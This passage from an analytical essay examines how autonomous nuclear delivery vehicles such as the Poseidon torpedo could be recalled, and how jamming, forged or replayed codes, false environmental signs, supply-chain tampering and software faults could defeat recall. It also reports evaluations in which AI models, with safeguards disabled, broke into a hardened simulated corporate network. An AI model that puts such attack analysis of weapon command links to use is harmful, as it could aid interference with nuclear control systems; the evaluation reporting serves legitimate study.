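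Both accounts show that a rule that sends a vehicle home works only if the vehicle knows where it is. Horowitz and colleagues cite the loss as evidence that encrypted links and automatic return "cannot always guarantee effective control". The loss does not show that anyone can take over a nuclear weapon in this way. False satellite-navigation signals could not mislead a Poseidon while it ran deep, because they would not reach it. They would matter if the torpedo came up to listen for a recall and used the same few minutes to check its position by satellite.

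## Signs in the environment as a fallback

A vehicle that receives no message might look for evidence in its surroundings of what its owner wants. Horowitz and colleagues give this idea only two sentences in their footnote. They mention "environmental signatures" that an enemy might corrupt, but don't say which signs the vehicle would look for, what sensors it would need or what it would do when it found a sign. No public design exists for a nuclear weapon that works this way. The nearest evidence comes from robots that leave marks for one another, and from nuclear forces that treat explosions or silence as signs that a government has fallen.

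### How stigmergy works

The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described stigmergy in 1959, in a study of how termites rebuild their nests without a leader. A termite drops a pellet of soil, which prompts other termites to add theirs beside it until the pellets form a pillar. *Expert Assessment of Stigmergy* (White, 2005), a report for Canada's defence department, extends the idea from insects to robots and communication networks.

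An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on its way home. Another ant that crosses the trail follows it, and if it finds food too, it lays more scent. The scent evaporates, so a trail to an exhausted source fades. Evaporation cancels the old instruction without any ant having to send a new one, but a trail lasts only as long as ants keep renewing it.

An ant trail works because the first ant knows where the food is. Similarly, a vehicle can learn of a recall from a trace only if whoever left the trace already knew that the owner had ordered one. If none of ten torpedoes had received the order, they could leave marks for one another for days without learning that Moscow had ordered a recall.

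### Digital pheromones

Drone engineers usually replace the scent with numbers. Kelly, Richter and Guirguis, in *Stealthy Attacks on Pheromone Swarming*, divide the ground into a grid and give each mark a strength s that falls with time and distance:

s = (S₀ − td)/αˣ

Here S₀ is the mark's initial strength, t is the number of time steps since a robot left it, d is the amount that evaporates at each step, x is the distance from the mark in cells, and α sets how sharply the mark weakens with distance. In the simulations, each robot leaves a repellent mark of strength 44 in the cell it has just left, with d = 4 and α = 2. At first the mark's strength is 44 in its own cell, 22 one cell away and 11 two cells away. After five steps these fall to 24, 12 and 6, and after 11 steps the mark is gone. Each robot adds up the marks around it and tends to avoid heavily marked cells, so the robots spread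 out instead of covering the same ground twice.

These marks exist only as data, not on the ground. Each robot keeps a list of them and sends it to a server, which passes it to the other robots. Digital pheromones of this kind therefore depend on the sort of link that a fallback is supposed to replace. When Kelly and colleagues simulated jamming with three robots, a jammer that blocked messages only when another robot was nearby caused 1.5 to 13.5 times as many collisions per blocked message as one that blocked everything.

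The same is true of "virtual stigmergy", a shared memory that *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) uses to help robots reach joint decisions. The robots' copies of the memory stay consistent only while a chain of communication connects the robots.

*Stigmergic Control of Dual Direction Communication Ferry Nodes for Denied Communication Environments* (Hietpas, 2018) comes closer to doing without a network. Hietpas simulated drones that carry messages between ground stations when an enemy has disrupted radio. The drones use digital pheromones linked to the stations to spread out evenly along their route without communicating with one another. But the stations must be in place beforehand, and the drones have to visit them.

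Researchers have also tried physical marks, mostly in laboratories. *GenGrid* (2025) points out that experimenters who use chemicals cannot control how fast a trail spreads and evaporates. Electronic tags in the floor store marks more reliably, but their size limits how finely a robot can draw a trail. *GenGrid* proposes a grid of lights instead. Both tags and lights need a specially fitted floor, which a vehicle crossing the Atlantic would not have.

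In 2015 Brigadier General Kevin Killea, then head of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, said that swarms should not depend on radio and gave termites as a model, according to Breaking Defense's *Learning From Termites*. He wanted machines similar enough to all react the same way to the same cue. The Navy had recently tested 13 uncrewed boats that coordinated their response to a mock enemy craft, but they still used radio. Killea also insisted that humans stay involved in any decision to use force.

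### False trails

An ordinary trail carries no proof of who laid it, and some animals exploit this. Slave-making ants release a chemical that their victims mistake for their own alarm scent, then steal the colony's young in the confusion. In *Hacking the Colony* (2022), Aswale, López and colleagues tested a similar trick on a simulated colony of 1,024 ants. Saboteurs laid food trails that led nowhere, and the other ants could not tell them from genuine ones.

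Without saboteurs, each ant collected an average of 21.74 pieces of food. With 32 saboteurs, about 3 percent of the colony, the average fell to 0.14, and only 13 percent of the honest ants brought any food home. Most of the others circled near the nest, following tangled false trails.

Sabotage was easier when false trails lasted longer. When the false trails never evaporated, four saboteurs were enough to cut the harvest to about 5 percent of normal. When they evaporated five times as fast as genuine ones, 128 saboteurs did about as much damage as 32 had done before. A recall sign in the ocean would have to last until the vehicle reached it, so a forged sign would last as long.

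Aswale and colleagues then gave the honest ants a second scent, a warning that they laid more heavily the longer they followed a trail without finding food. At the best settings, each ant collected more than 8 pieces of food, a large recovery but still less than half the normal amount. The defence failed when saboteurs made up half the colony and their trails never evaporated. The false trails outlasted the warnings, and each ant collected only 0.35 pieces.

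A later defence records which robot laid each trail. Luna and Lu (2025), in *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, simulated 24 foraging robots and fewer hijacked ones that lured them to capture sites. The software groups nearby trails, links groups that share a maker and estimates how long each trip should take. If a robot fails to return in time, the software gives a strike to every robot linked to that group of trails, and it isolates any robot with five strikes from the swarm. If the missing robot turns up late, the software removes a strike, because an obstacle may have delayed it.

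When the hijacked robots equalled 10 percent of the foragers, collection fell from about 85 percent to 58 percent. The defence improved collection by about 16 percent in that case. Across all the trials, it reduced captures by up to 66 percent. Most captures came in the first minutes, before enough robots had gone missing for the software to identify the culprits.

This approach suits a swarm that makes many trips and can tolerate losing some of its members. A nuclear torpedo makes one trip, so it could not learn from earlier mistakes. It would also need a way to verify who left a sign, which would make the sign an authenticated message.

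*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes the broader aim of current research as finding compromised links and excluding the information they carry, while still getting important information through on legitimate ones. A swarm with many links can exclude a few, but a lone vehicle that rejects its only sign has to fall back on its lost-link rule.

### What a recall needs from a sign

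A vehicle could also watch for events that nobody arranges for its benefit, such as nuclear explosions or the disappearance of a national broadcast. This is not stigmergy in Grassé's sense, because no friendly agent has left a trace to guide the others, though the phrase "environmental signatures" is broad enough to cover it. Traces and events have different weaknesses as substitutes for a recall order:

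| What a recall needs | Trace left by a friendly ship or vehicle | Event that the vehicle observes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach across an ocean | Poor, because a trace stays near where someone left it | Good for the sound of large underwater explosions, poor for broadcasts, which fade in seawater |
| Persistence | Limited, because water dilutes and moves the trace | An explosion is brief, while a silence lasts until someone ends it |
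| One clear meaning | Possible if the owner fixes the meaning before launch | Poor, because explosions and silences have many causes |
| Resistance to forgery | Poor without a secret code | A nuclear explosion is hard to fake, but a broadcast is easier to interrupt |
| Cancellation | Difficult, because the owner cannot collect the trace again | Impossible for an explosion, possible for a broadcast that resumes |

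Reach is a severe problem for a chemical trace. A current of 10 centimetres per second would carry it only about 21 kilometres during a Poseidon's 57-hour run from the Barents Sea, so a ship would have to lay the trace ahead of the torpedo, across every path it might take. If the ship spread one tonne of chemical evenly through a curtain of water 100 kilometres wide, one kilometre deep and one kilometre thick, the concentration would be about one part in 100 billion, and a torpedo at 70 knots would cross the curtain in 28 seconds. A ship that knew the route well enough to do this could more easily send the recall by sound.

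Signs of events such as an explosion or a broadcaster going off the air can reach a vehicle more easily than a recall order, but they rarely show whether it should turn back. They are evidence that a war has started and don't indicate whether a government wants to stop it. If Russia discovered that it had launched a torpedo by mistake, there would be no explosion or lost broadcast for the torpedo to detect.

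A designer could instead program a vehicle that receives no messages to abandon its attack unless it detects signs of a nuclear strike on its own country. This rule might stop a torpedo launched on a false warning. But it would also stop a first strike that the government intended, and a vehicle that detected the first explosions would still attack even if governments then agreed to a ceasefire.

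### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, combined several such signs, though to permit retaliation rather than to stop it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

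Podvig (2025) gives stricter conditions in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, where Perimeter is the name for the rockets that would broadcast the launch order to missile silos. In his account, the leadership first had to send a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. A reserve command post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff (the military high command) had been lost.

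Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this the Soviet Union ever put into service. Horowitz and colleagues cite some who said it developed a "dead hand" but never deployed it, and others who said the system was active. Part of the disagreement may be over whether "dead hand" means a fully automatic system. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode, which the leadership would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. According to the documents, the idea lacked support and the system never ran that way. The best evidence therefore indicates that a person would still have had to judge the situation.

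That person could have asked whether a single explosion was an accident. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against one missile or even one detonation. A torpedo would need a fixed threshold instead. It also could not use the check for contact with the General Staff in the same way, because losing contact is normal for a vehicle 1,000 metres down but rare and alarming for a command post connected by cable and radio.

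### The British radio check

British missile submarines reportedly use the absence of a broadcast as one sign that their government no longer exists. Each prime minister writes a secret letter to the submarine commanders with instructions for that case. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, says that a commander who suspects a devastating strike may open the letter only after a long, multi-step process. Gower, who once oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, does not list the steps, most of which remain classified.

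The best-known check is one described by the historian Peter Hennessy. The Independent reports his claim that the commander's final step is to find out whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, is still on the air. An account quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007) calls this one of the very last tests and says it takes several days. The rule in 1983 was quicker. According to the encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, commanders were to open a letter from the head of the fleet after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if naval communications had stopped for four hours.

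Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, which refer to four hours or several days of silence, and with Gower's statement that the submarines' missiles normally have no targets set and need several days' notice to fire. If the report is true, it shows how easily an ordinary interruption can look like a sign of war.

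The radio check is useful because it is one of many checks and because a crew interprets the result. Even if the crew correctly concludes that the government is gone, they only go on to open the letter, which may tell the commander not to retaliate. The crew can also bring an antenna close enough to the surface to receive broadcasts. A Poseidon at full depth would receive no broadcasts, whether or not London or Moscow had been destroyed.

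### The signals B-59 did not understand

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy used explosions as signals. The United States notified Moscow that its ships would drop four or five harmless charges to tell a submerged submarine to surface. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped such charges around B-59, a Soviet submarine in the Atlantic that carried a nuclear torpedo. Members of the crew later said that the notice had never reached them.

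Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to other officers, among them Vasily Arkhipov, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and some accounts place the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it. In all of these accounts, the crew had no way to know what the charges meant.

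The owner of an autonomous torpedo could avoid that failure by storing the signal's meaning on board before launch. But any navy can drop a set number of explosive charges, so an enemy that learned the signal could copy it. The owner could make the pattern of explosions secret and different for each vehicle, but this would turn the sign into a coded acoustic message, which would have to meet the same requirements for range, timing and authentication as any other.

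### How false alarms add up

Sensors record physical effects, and someone has to decide in advance what those effects mean. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the system had detected flashes, but its displays reported a missile strike to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. Petrov looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. A vehicle alone at sea would have to act on its programmed interpretation.

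Even with a small error rate, the risk of a false recall becomes serious over a long journey. Suppose a vehicle looks for a recall sign every hour, and each check has an independent 1 percent chance of finding one that is not there. On the 41-hour run from the Denmark Strait, the chance of at least one false recall is 1 − 0.99⁴¹, or about 34 percent. On the 57-hour run from the Barents Sea, it is about 44 percent.

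If ten vehicles make errors independently, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will wrongly turn back during a 41-hour run, but almost no chance that all ten will. If all ten respond to the same misleading event, such as an undersea earthquake, there is a 34 percent chance of losing the whole attack. Strategic Air Command's fear of losing an entire force to one false signal applies here too.

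Most of the recalls would also be mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that leaders want to recall 10 percent of missions and the vehicle detects a genuine sign nine times out of ten. Genuine signs would then stop 9 percent of all missions, and false alarms another 30 percent. Leaders would have wanted to recall fewer than one in four of the vehicles that turned back.

A designer can lower the chance of a false recall in several ways. Keeping it to 1 percent over 41 hours would require an error rate of about 1 in 4,000 per check. The designer could also require two different signs at once. If each has a 1 percent error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of a false recall falls to about 0.4 percent. But the vehicle would then detect both genuine signs only 81 percent of the time, and a single storm or explosion could produce both false ones. Using the fallback only while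 the link is down also helps, because a 12-hour break involves only 12 checks and an 11 percent chance of a false recall.

These errors are far worse if the sign permits an attack instead of stopping one, because the 34 percent would then be the chance that a vehicle attacks when it should not. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

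A false alarm would do less harm if the sign only prompted the torpedo to come up and listen for a coded order. It would then delay the torpedo by about 20 minutes instead of ending the mission. With an average of 0.41 false alarms on a 41-hour run, the expected delay would be about eight minutes. The sign would not replace the recall link, because the owner would still need a working transmitter, but it could shorten the wait between scheduled checks. An enemy who discovered the sign could not use it to recall the torpedo, but could use it to draw the torpedo towards the surface.

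## How jamming, forgery and hacking affect each design

An enemy can interfere with a recall order on its way to the vehicle or inside the vehicle. A fully autonomous vehicle has no recall link to attack, but its computer can still contain faults or hidden changes someone made before launch.

### A blocked recall and a false one

A blocked recall lets an attack go ahead after the owner has cancelled it, while a false recall stops an attack the owner still wants.

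The target country has the clearest reason to send a false recall. It would rarely want to block a genuine one, because the weapon would then hit it. Others would have a motive to block one, such as a third state that would gain from the war, a terrorist group, or officers in the owner's own forces who oppose the recall. The target country might still block a recall by accident if it attacks the transmitters that would carry it. They are obvious targets because they may also carry orders to the owner's submarines.

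The lost-link rule changes these motives. Under a fail-safe rule, a vehicle needs regular permission to continue, so the target country can stop it by jamming the link. That is easier than forging a recall, because jamming needs only a strong enough transmitter and not the secret code.

In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) distinguishes attacks that disable nuclear weapons from attacks that help bring about their use. He expects most attempts to disable weapons to come from states and most attempts to enable their use to come from non-state groups. Defences against the two can conflict, because extra checks that keep intruders out also make a weapon harder to use. In his view, the United States, Russia and to a lesser extent China care most about making sure their weapons will work. A government with that priority would fear a false recall more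 than a blocked one, and might prefer a vehicle with no recall link.

### Jamming

Jamming means transmitting noise to drown out the real signal. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, explains that a distant jammer can work in the high-frequency (HF) and very-low-frequency (VLF) bands because those signals travel over the horizon. At the highest frequencies, a jammer needs a clear line of sight to the receiver.

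Seawater weakens jamming noise and the recall signal equally, so depth does not protect a torpedo's receiver from radio jamming. The scale of ELF equipment gives more protection, because an enemy jamming from far away would need an installation as large as the one at Clam Lake. A small transmitter could jam the signal only from close by, and an enemy that knew the torpedo's position that precisely could try to sink it instead.

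Sound is easier to jam. In the deep sound channel, a signal loses about 10 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. A jammer 500 kilometres from the torpedo would need only a tenth of the power of the owner's source 5,000 kilometres away, and even less at frequencies that the water absorbs. The noise would reveal the jammer's position, but a country defending its own coast might accept that.

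A cruise missile such as Burevestnik can receive radio signals throughout its flight. But it flies towards the enemy's jammers, so the link may be least reliable when the last chance to recall the missile comes.

Carter lists several ways to resist jamming: using a more powerful transmitter, using directional antennas, spreading the signal over a wider band of frequencies, and lowering the data rate, which in effect repeats the message. Directional antennas suit satellites better than submerged vehicles, because a directional antenna has to be large compared with the wavelength, which is about 3,700 kilometres at 82 Hz. Such a low frequency also leaves very little bandwidth for spreading the signal.

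Sending a message ten times can still gain up to 10 decibels against noise, although the jammer can cancel the gain with ten times the power. Carter adds that the pattern of repetition must stay secret, or the jammer can concentrate on those transmissions. Listening times must also stay secret. An enemy who learns that a torpedo listens every six hours has to jam only a few short periods, so irregular checks are safer.

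### Losing the transmitters

Destroying a transmitter blocks recalls for much longer than jamming does. Carter judged that an enemy could easily destroy the large VLF stations on land at the start of a nuclear war, and he called the Wisconsin ELF system extremely vulnerable to nuclear attack. The US Navy planned to rely heavily in wartime on TACAMO aircraft, which receive orders from the national leadership and rebroadcast them on VLF through trailing antennas several miles long.

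Similar aircraft could relay a recall to a torpedo that came close enough to the surface to receive VLF. An ELF antenna is far too large for an aircraft, so a torpedo that relied on ELF to listen at 100 metres could not receive a recall at that depth if the station were lost.

If a low-frequency station survived, its signals would probably still get through. High-altitude nuclear explosions disturb the ionosphere. They can black out high-frequency radio for long periods and interrupt some satellite links, but according to Carter, ELF and VLF signals would still travel well over long distances.

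An attack could also kill the people with authority to order a recall. Carter noted that American military leaders had suggested attacking the Soviet leadership, and he asked who would then be left to cooperate in ending the war. Frankel's proposal to store recall codes at several protected sites would help only if someone at one of those sites had the authority to use the codes.

### Replaying an old message

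An enemy can record a genuine message and send it again later without being able to read it. If each recall code works for only one vehicle on one mission, a replay does little harm, because the vehicle that received the original has already stopped. If the owner reuses a code, a recording of the earlier recall could stop the later mission.

Replays are more dangerous when a vehicle depends on permissions or test signals. Someone who wanted an attack to go ahead could keep sending a recorded permission after the owner had stopped sending real ones. A recorded test signal could hide that the link was down. The owner can prevent both by using a fresh code for each period and having the vehicle reject codes from earlier periods.

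Messages can also arrive in the wrong order without any enemy interference. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives an example from a fictional system modelled on American missile defences. A computer detects a possible threat and sends an "enable" command to a launcher. It then identifies the object as friendly and sends a "disable" command through another channel. If the "enable" command is delayed and arrives after the "disable" command, the launcher is left enabled.

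A recall sent by satellite could arrive before an earlier order to proceed sent over a slow ELF channel. Numbering the messages would let the vehicle follow the latest order sent instead of the latest to arrive. A simpler rule would make any valid recall final.

### Authentication on a slow channel

A longer code is harder to guess but takes longer to send. Carter gives the data rate of an ELF system as a few bits per minute. Suppose the rate is one bit per minute and a Poseidon is on the 41-hour run from the Denmark Strait. The last column shows the risk that an enemy guesses the code if it spends the whole voyage sending guesses at the same rate, without repeating any.

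| Code length | Time to send | Complete codes in 41 hours | Chance that an enemy guesses the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 minutes | 307 | Certain |
| 16 bits | 16 minutes | 153 | 1 in 430 |
| 32 bits | 32 minutes | 76 | 1 in 57 million |
| 64 bits | 64 minutes | 38 | About 1 in 5 × 10¹⁷ |

If ELF were the only channel, a 32-bit code would probably be enough, because the slow rate limits the enemy's guesses as well as the owner's orders. But if the vehicle also accepts codes by sound at 100 bits per second, a nearby enemy could try every 16-bit code in under three hours. In 41 hours, it could make about 460,000 guesses at a 32-bit code, with a 1 in 9,300 chance of success.

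A 64-bit code makes Frankel's tight limit on attempts largely unnecessary. Even if the receiver allowed a million attempts, the chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 18 trillion.

A longer code also lets the receiver tolerate transmission errors. If each bit has a 1 percent chance of arriving wrong, a 64-bit code arrives intact only 53 percent of the time. A receiver that allows up to three wrong bits would accept the code 99.6 percent of the time. This tolerance makes the code easier to guess, but each guess still has only about a 1 in 400 trillion chance of success. With a 16-bit code, the same tolerance would give each guess about a 1 percent chance.

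The main drawback of the longer code is that the vehicle must listen for longer. If it had to slow from 70 knots to 10 for 64 minutes at each check, it would lose about 55 minutes per check. Nine checks would add about eight hours to the 57-hour run from the Barents Sea.

Sending each vehicle its own code multiplies the transmission time. With ten Poseidons at sea, one round of 64-bit codes would take 10.7 hours, so the owner could complete only three rounds in 41 hours and could not send each vehicle a permission every six hours. A single shared code would recall all ten in 64 minutes, but anyone who stole it could also stop all ten.

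A short ELF alert could reduce the delay by telling the torpedo to come up and receive the full code by satellite, much as the US Navy used ELF as a "bellringer". An enemy might guess an alert of only eight bits, but a false alert would only bring the torpedo up to listen, not recall it.

### Random codes and the cryptographic findings of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased AI models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used online. The companies did not name the affected systems, but their call for a faster move to post-quantum standards suggests that the flaws are in older public-key cryptography.

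In a public-key system, the sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The two keys are mathematically related, so the system is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature in some other way. A mathematical discovery can therefore break the system even if nobody steals the private key.

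Frankel's recall code is random, and both ends hold it in advance. It has no mathematical relation to anything an enemy can see, so even an enemy with unlimited computing power could only guess or steal it. The 2026 findings do not weaken such codes.

Public-key signatures would also be impractical on a very slow channel. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long, so it would take eight and a half hours to send at one bit per minute. The shortest signature under ML-DSA, one of the American post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, which would take more than 13 days.

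The findings could still matter elsewhere in the recall system. The owner might use public-key methods to protect the network between headquarters and the transmitter, or to sign the software that technicians load into the vehicle in port. If those methods were weak, an intruder might get in without guessing the recall code.

### Forging an order from inside

A long code offers little protection against an intruder inside the owner's communications system. Futter mentions a backdoor, or hidden way in, discovered in the 1990s in the naval broadcast system that carried American launch orders. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) describes a US Navy safeguard that would help against false orders sent this way. If a launch order comes at an unexpected time, the submarine must surface and validate it.

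A torpedo could likewise rise after receiving a recall and look for confirmation on a second channel, but a genuine recall would then fail if either channel failed. If each channel failed 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier model, and the failures were independent, the torpedo would miss 51 percent of genuine recalls. If it accepted a recall from either channel, it would miss only 9 percent, but an intruder would need to break into only one channel.

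### Hacking through the link

An attacker can also send a message that exploits a flaw in the receiver's software instead of passing its checks. This risk increases with the number of things the receiver can do. Frankel's device only has to compare codes, but a receiver that also accepts new targets, routes or software has to handle many more kinds of message, and the software that handles each kind could contain a mistake.

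Leveson argues for simple designs that prevent intruders from doing harm even after they get in. On that principle, the recall receiver would be a separate device that could only stop the attack. An intruder could still use the receiver to disable the vehicle, but not to redirect it.

A slow link adds some protection. At one bit per minute, an intruder could send at most about 300 bytes in 41 hours, and the vehicle could not reply over ELF to show whether the attack had worked. At 100 bits per second, the intruder could send about 1.8 megabytes in the same time, enough for a substantial program.

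Real weapons have had basic security flaws. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) cites a 2018 report by GAO, the congressional auditor. According to the report, testers used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems and operate largely undetected, partly because of weak password practices and unencrypted communications. GAO staff confirmed that the study covered nuclear systems, but the report did not name the flawed systems, so it does not show that anyone took over a nuclear weapon.

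### Hacking without a link

A vehicle with no link can still be hacked before it leaves port. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an intruder could gain physical access to an isolated system or plant malicious software through the equipment that technicians use to maintain it. Unal and Lewis write that a submerged submarine has no connection to outside networks, but an intruder could reach its systems during maintenance in dock.

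Unal and Lewis list 13 parts of nuclear weapons systems that might be open to cyberattack. At least four involve work before launch: transport, laboratories and assembly plants, targeting information, and the position of the launch platform. Having no link after launch protects none of these. For example, if the submarine gave a torpedo the wrong starting position, the error could persist all the way across the ocean.

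Someone could also attack through the supply chain, by altering a computer chip during design or manufacture so that it appears to work normally but later corrupts data or stops working. Most countries buy chips on the world market. Debris from a North Korean Unha-3 rocket launched in 2012 included parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. According to Unal and Lewis, Russia had until recently relied on domestic computer hardware but had begun to import some. They do not say whether any imported parts went into Poseidon.

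An insider could also compromise the vehicle, deliberately or by accident. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) gives this risk as one reason to doubt that technical measures alone can secure nuclear weapons.

An enemy that captured a vehicle could study its software, as Iran had a chance to do with an American RQ-170 drone. If the captured vehicle held the same recall code as others, the enemy might be able to stop them all. Giving each vehicle its own code limits that damage, but the enemy could still find software flaws that the whole fleet shares.

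A vehicle that accepts no orders may still take in information. A cruise missile that corrects its course by satellite navigation, for example, is vulnerable to false navigation signals. Removing the command link therefore closes one route of attack but leaves several others.

Full autonomy also removes a way to respond to design flaws discovered after launch. The owner of a recallable vehicle could try to stop it, provided the recall device still worked. The owner of a fully autonomous vehicle could only warn the country in its path. Borja describes how hard it can be to correct a design flaw once a product is in use. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in the processors of almost all modern computers and smartphones. Manufacturers issued many software patches, but none completely solved the problem, and replacing the hardware was not an option because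 every chip then on sale had the flaw.

### How likely such attacks are

Unal (2018) writes in *Cyber Armageddon* that attacking a nuclear weapons system would take extraordinary capabilities that only states have, because the attacker would need virtual or physical access to closed networks. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer found no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system as of September 2018. Unal and Lewis cite press reports that the United States had infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. A government that suffered or carried out such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public record is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

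AI has since made at least one part of the work much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

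The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

The results show even less about a torpedo at sea. The models worked through a live network connection, on ordinary Windows systems, with constant feedback on their attempts. A torpedo at depth has no such connection, and its computers are probably quite different. The tests are more relevant to the office networks of the companies that design the vehicle, write its software and supply its parts. An intruder there might find a flaw or alter a file long before launch, though getting the change into an isolated weapon would take another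 step.

### No crew to intervene

A person aboard can sometimes defeat an attack on the vehicle's computer. Horowitz and colleagues point out that someone with physical access can switch the computer off or disconnect critical systems by hand. An uncrewed vehicle has only the safeguards its designers built in.

Ballistic missiles have no crew either, but an intruder or a fault would have more than 100 times as long to disrupt a Poseidon travelling to its target from the Barents Sea as to disrupt a missile in flight. Designers could add a simple circuit, separate from the main computer, that disarmed the warhead if the vehicle strayed outside set limits of time, depth or position. But that circuit could also fail or trip by mistake and stop an intended attack.

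### Ordinary faults

A nuclear system can fail without being attacked. In 2010, a hardware failure took 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming offline for nearly an hour, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. Futter cites a warning from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that terrorists or other unauthorised people might have been able to exploit the loss of control to cause a launch, though nobody is known to have tried.

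Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, produced brief false signals when it lowered its legs. Its software was designed to treat those signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson uses the case to argue that testing each part separately is not enough.

Leveson also describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at another aircraft during a planned test and fired a dummy missile. The software calculated that an antenna was in the dummy's way and fired a live missile from a better position instead. A torpedo's software could likewise follow its rules and still do something nobody wanted, especially if it had never been tested on a journey lasting days.

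A navy that rehearsed recalls could accidentally stop a real vehicle with a practice message. A similar error could occur in Leveson's fictional missile-defence system, where a command meant for a simulator could reach a live launcher during the short delay before the control computer registered that the launcher was connected to real missiles. Separate codes for exercises would reduce the risk, provided nobody loaded the wrong set.

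Small navigation errors grow over long distances. A constant heading error of one degree would put a torpedo about 50 nautical miles off course after the 2,900-mile run from the Denmark Strait. The Snark's drift in 1956 was more than four times as large. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a weapon that hit the wrong target could widen a war or strike a third country. They were writing about vehicles that choose their own targets, which Poseidon is not known to do, but a navigation fault could have the same effect.

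A recall could stop a vehicle that had gone off course, but only if the owner knew about the fault. The owner would see little sign of a fault in a torpedo that runs deep and sends no reports. The recall link is therefore most useful for faults that engineers discover on land, such as an error in software the whole fleet uses.

### Catalytic escalation

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party starts or worsens a conflict between two other states. In the worst case Horowitz and colleagues describe, the third party hacks one state's nuclear launch platform and uses it to attack another. They consider this less likely than other dangers but see a similar risk in delivery vehicles that depend on outside communications.

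A third party could not use a stop-only recall receiver to launch a torpedo or choose its target, but it could still block a genuine recall. Suppose Russia launched a Poseidon by mistake, ordered it to stop and told the United States that the danger was over. If a third party blocked the order, the torpedo would keep going, and the United States might conclude that Russia had lied.

A false recall could also make a conflict worse. If Russian commanders discovered that their torpedoes had turned back without orders, they would probably suspect the United States first. They might fear that their other nuclear weapons were compromised too, and feel pressure to use them before losing them. Futter warns of false-flag attacks, in which one party makes its attack look like another's. A vehicle that cannot report back would give investigators little evidence to distinguish a forged recall from a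 fault.

An environmental fallback gives a third party another way to deceive the vehicle. An attacker could jam the link, forcing the vehicle to rely on signs around it, and then supply a false sign without needing the recall code, much as the saboteurs in the ant simulations laid false trails. The fallback could therefore undo much of the protection of a strong code, unless signs could only prompt the vehicle to look for a coded order.

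### The three designs compared

The table assumes that the recall receiver can only stop an attack, and that a sign can also stop one when the link is down.

| Attack or fault | Recallable vehicle | Fully autonomous vehicle | Recallable vehicle with environmental fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Blocks a recall, or stops a wanted attack if the vehicle needs permissions | No effect | Blocks a recall and makes the vehicle rely on signs |
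| Loss of transmitters or commanders | Same effects as jamming, possibly for the rest of the mission | No effect, because no recall was possible | Leaves the vehicle relying on signs, possibly for the rest of the mission |
| Replayed or forged messages | Unlikely to work against long, fresh codes, unless an enemy steals them | No effect from false orders, though false navigation signals may still work | Codes protect messages, but an enemy can create a false sign without one |
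| Software flaw reached through the link | Possible, but less likely with a simple receiver | No route through a command link | Possible through the link, and perhaps through the sensors |
| Tampering during maintenance or manufacture, or after capture | Possible, but a recall may stop the vehicle if the recall device still works | Possible, with no recall as a remedy | Possible, and tampering could also change how the vehicle interprets signs |
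| Ordinary software or navigation fault | A recall may help if the owner learns of the fault | No recall is possible | A recall may help, but the extra sensors and rules can also fail |
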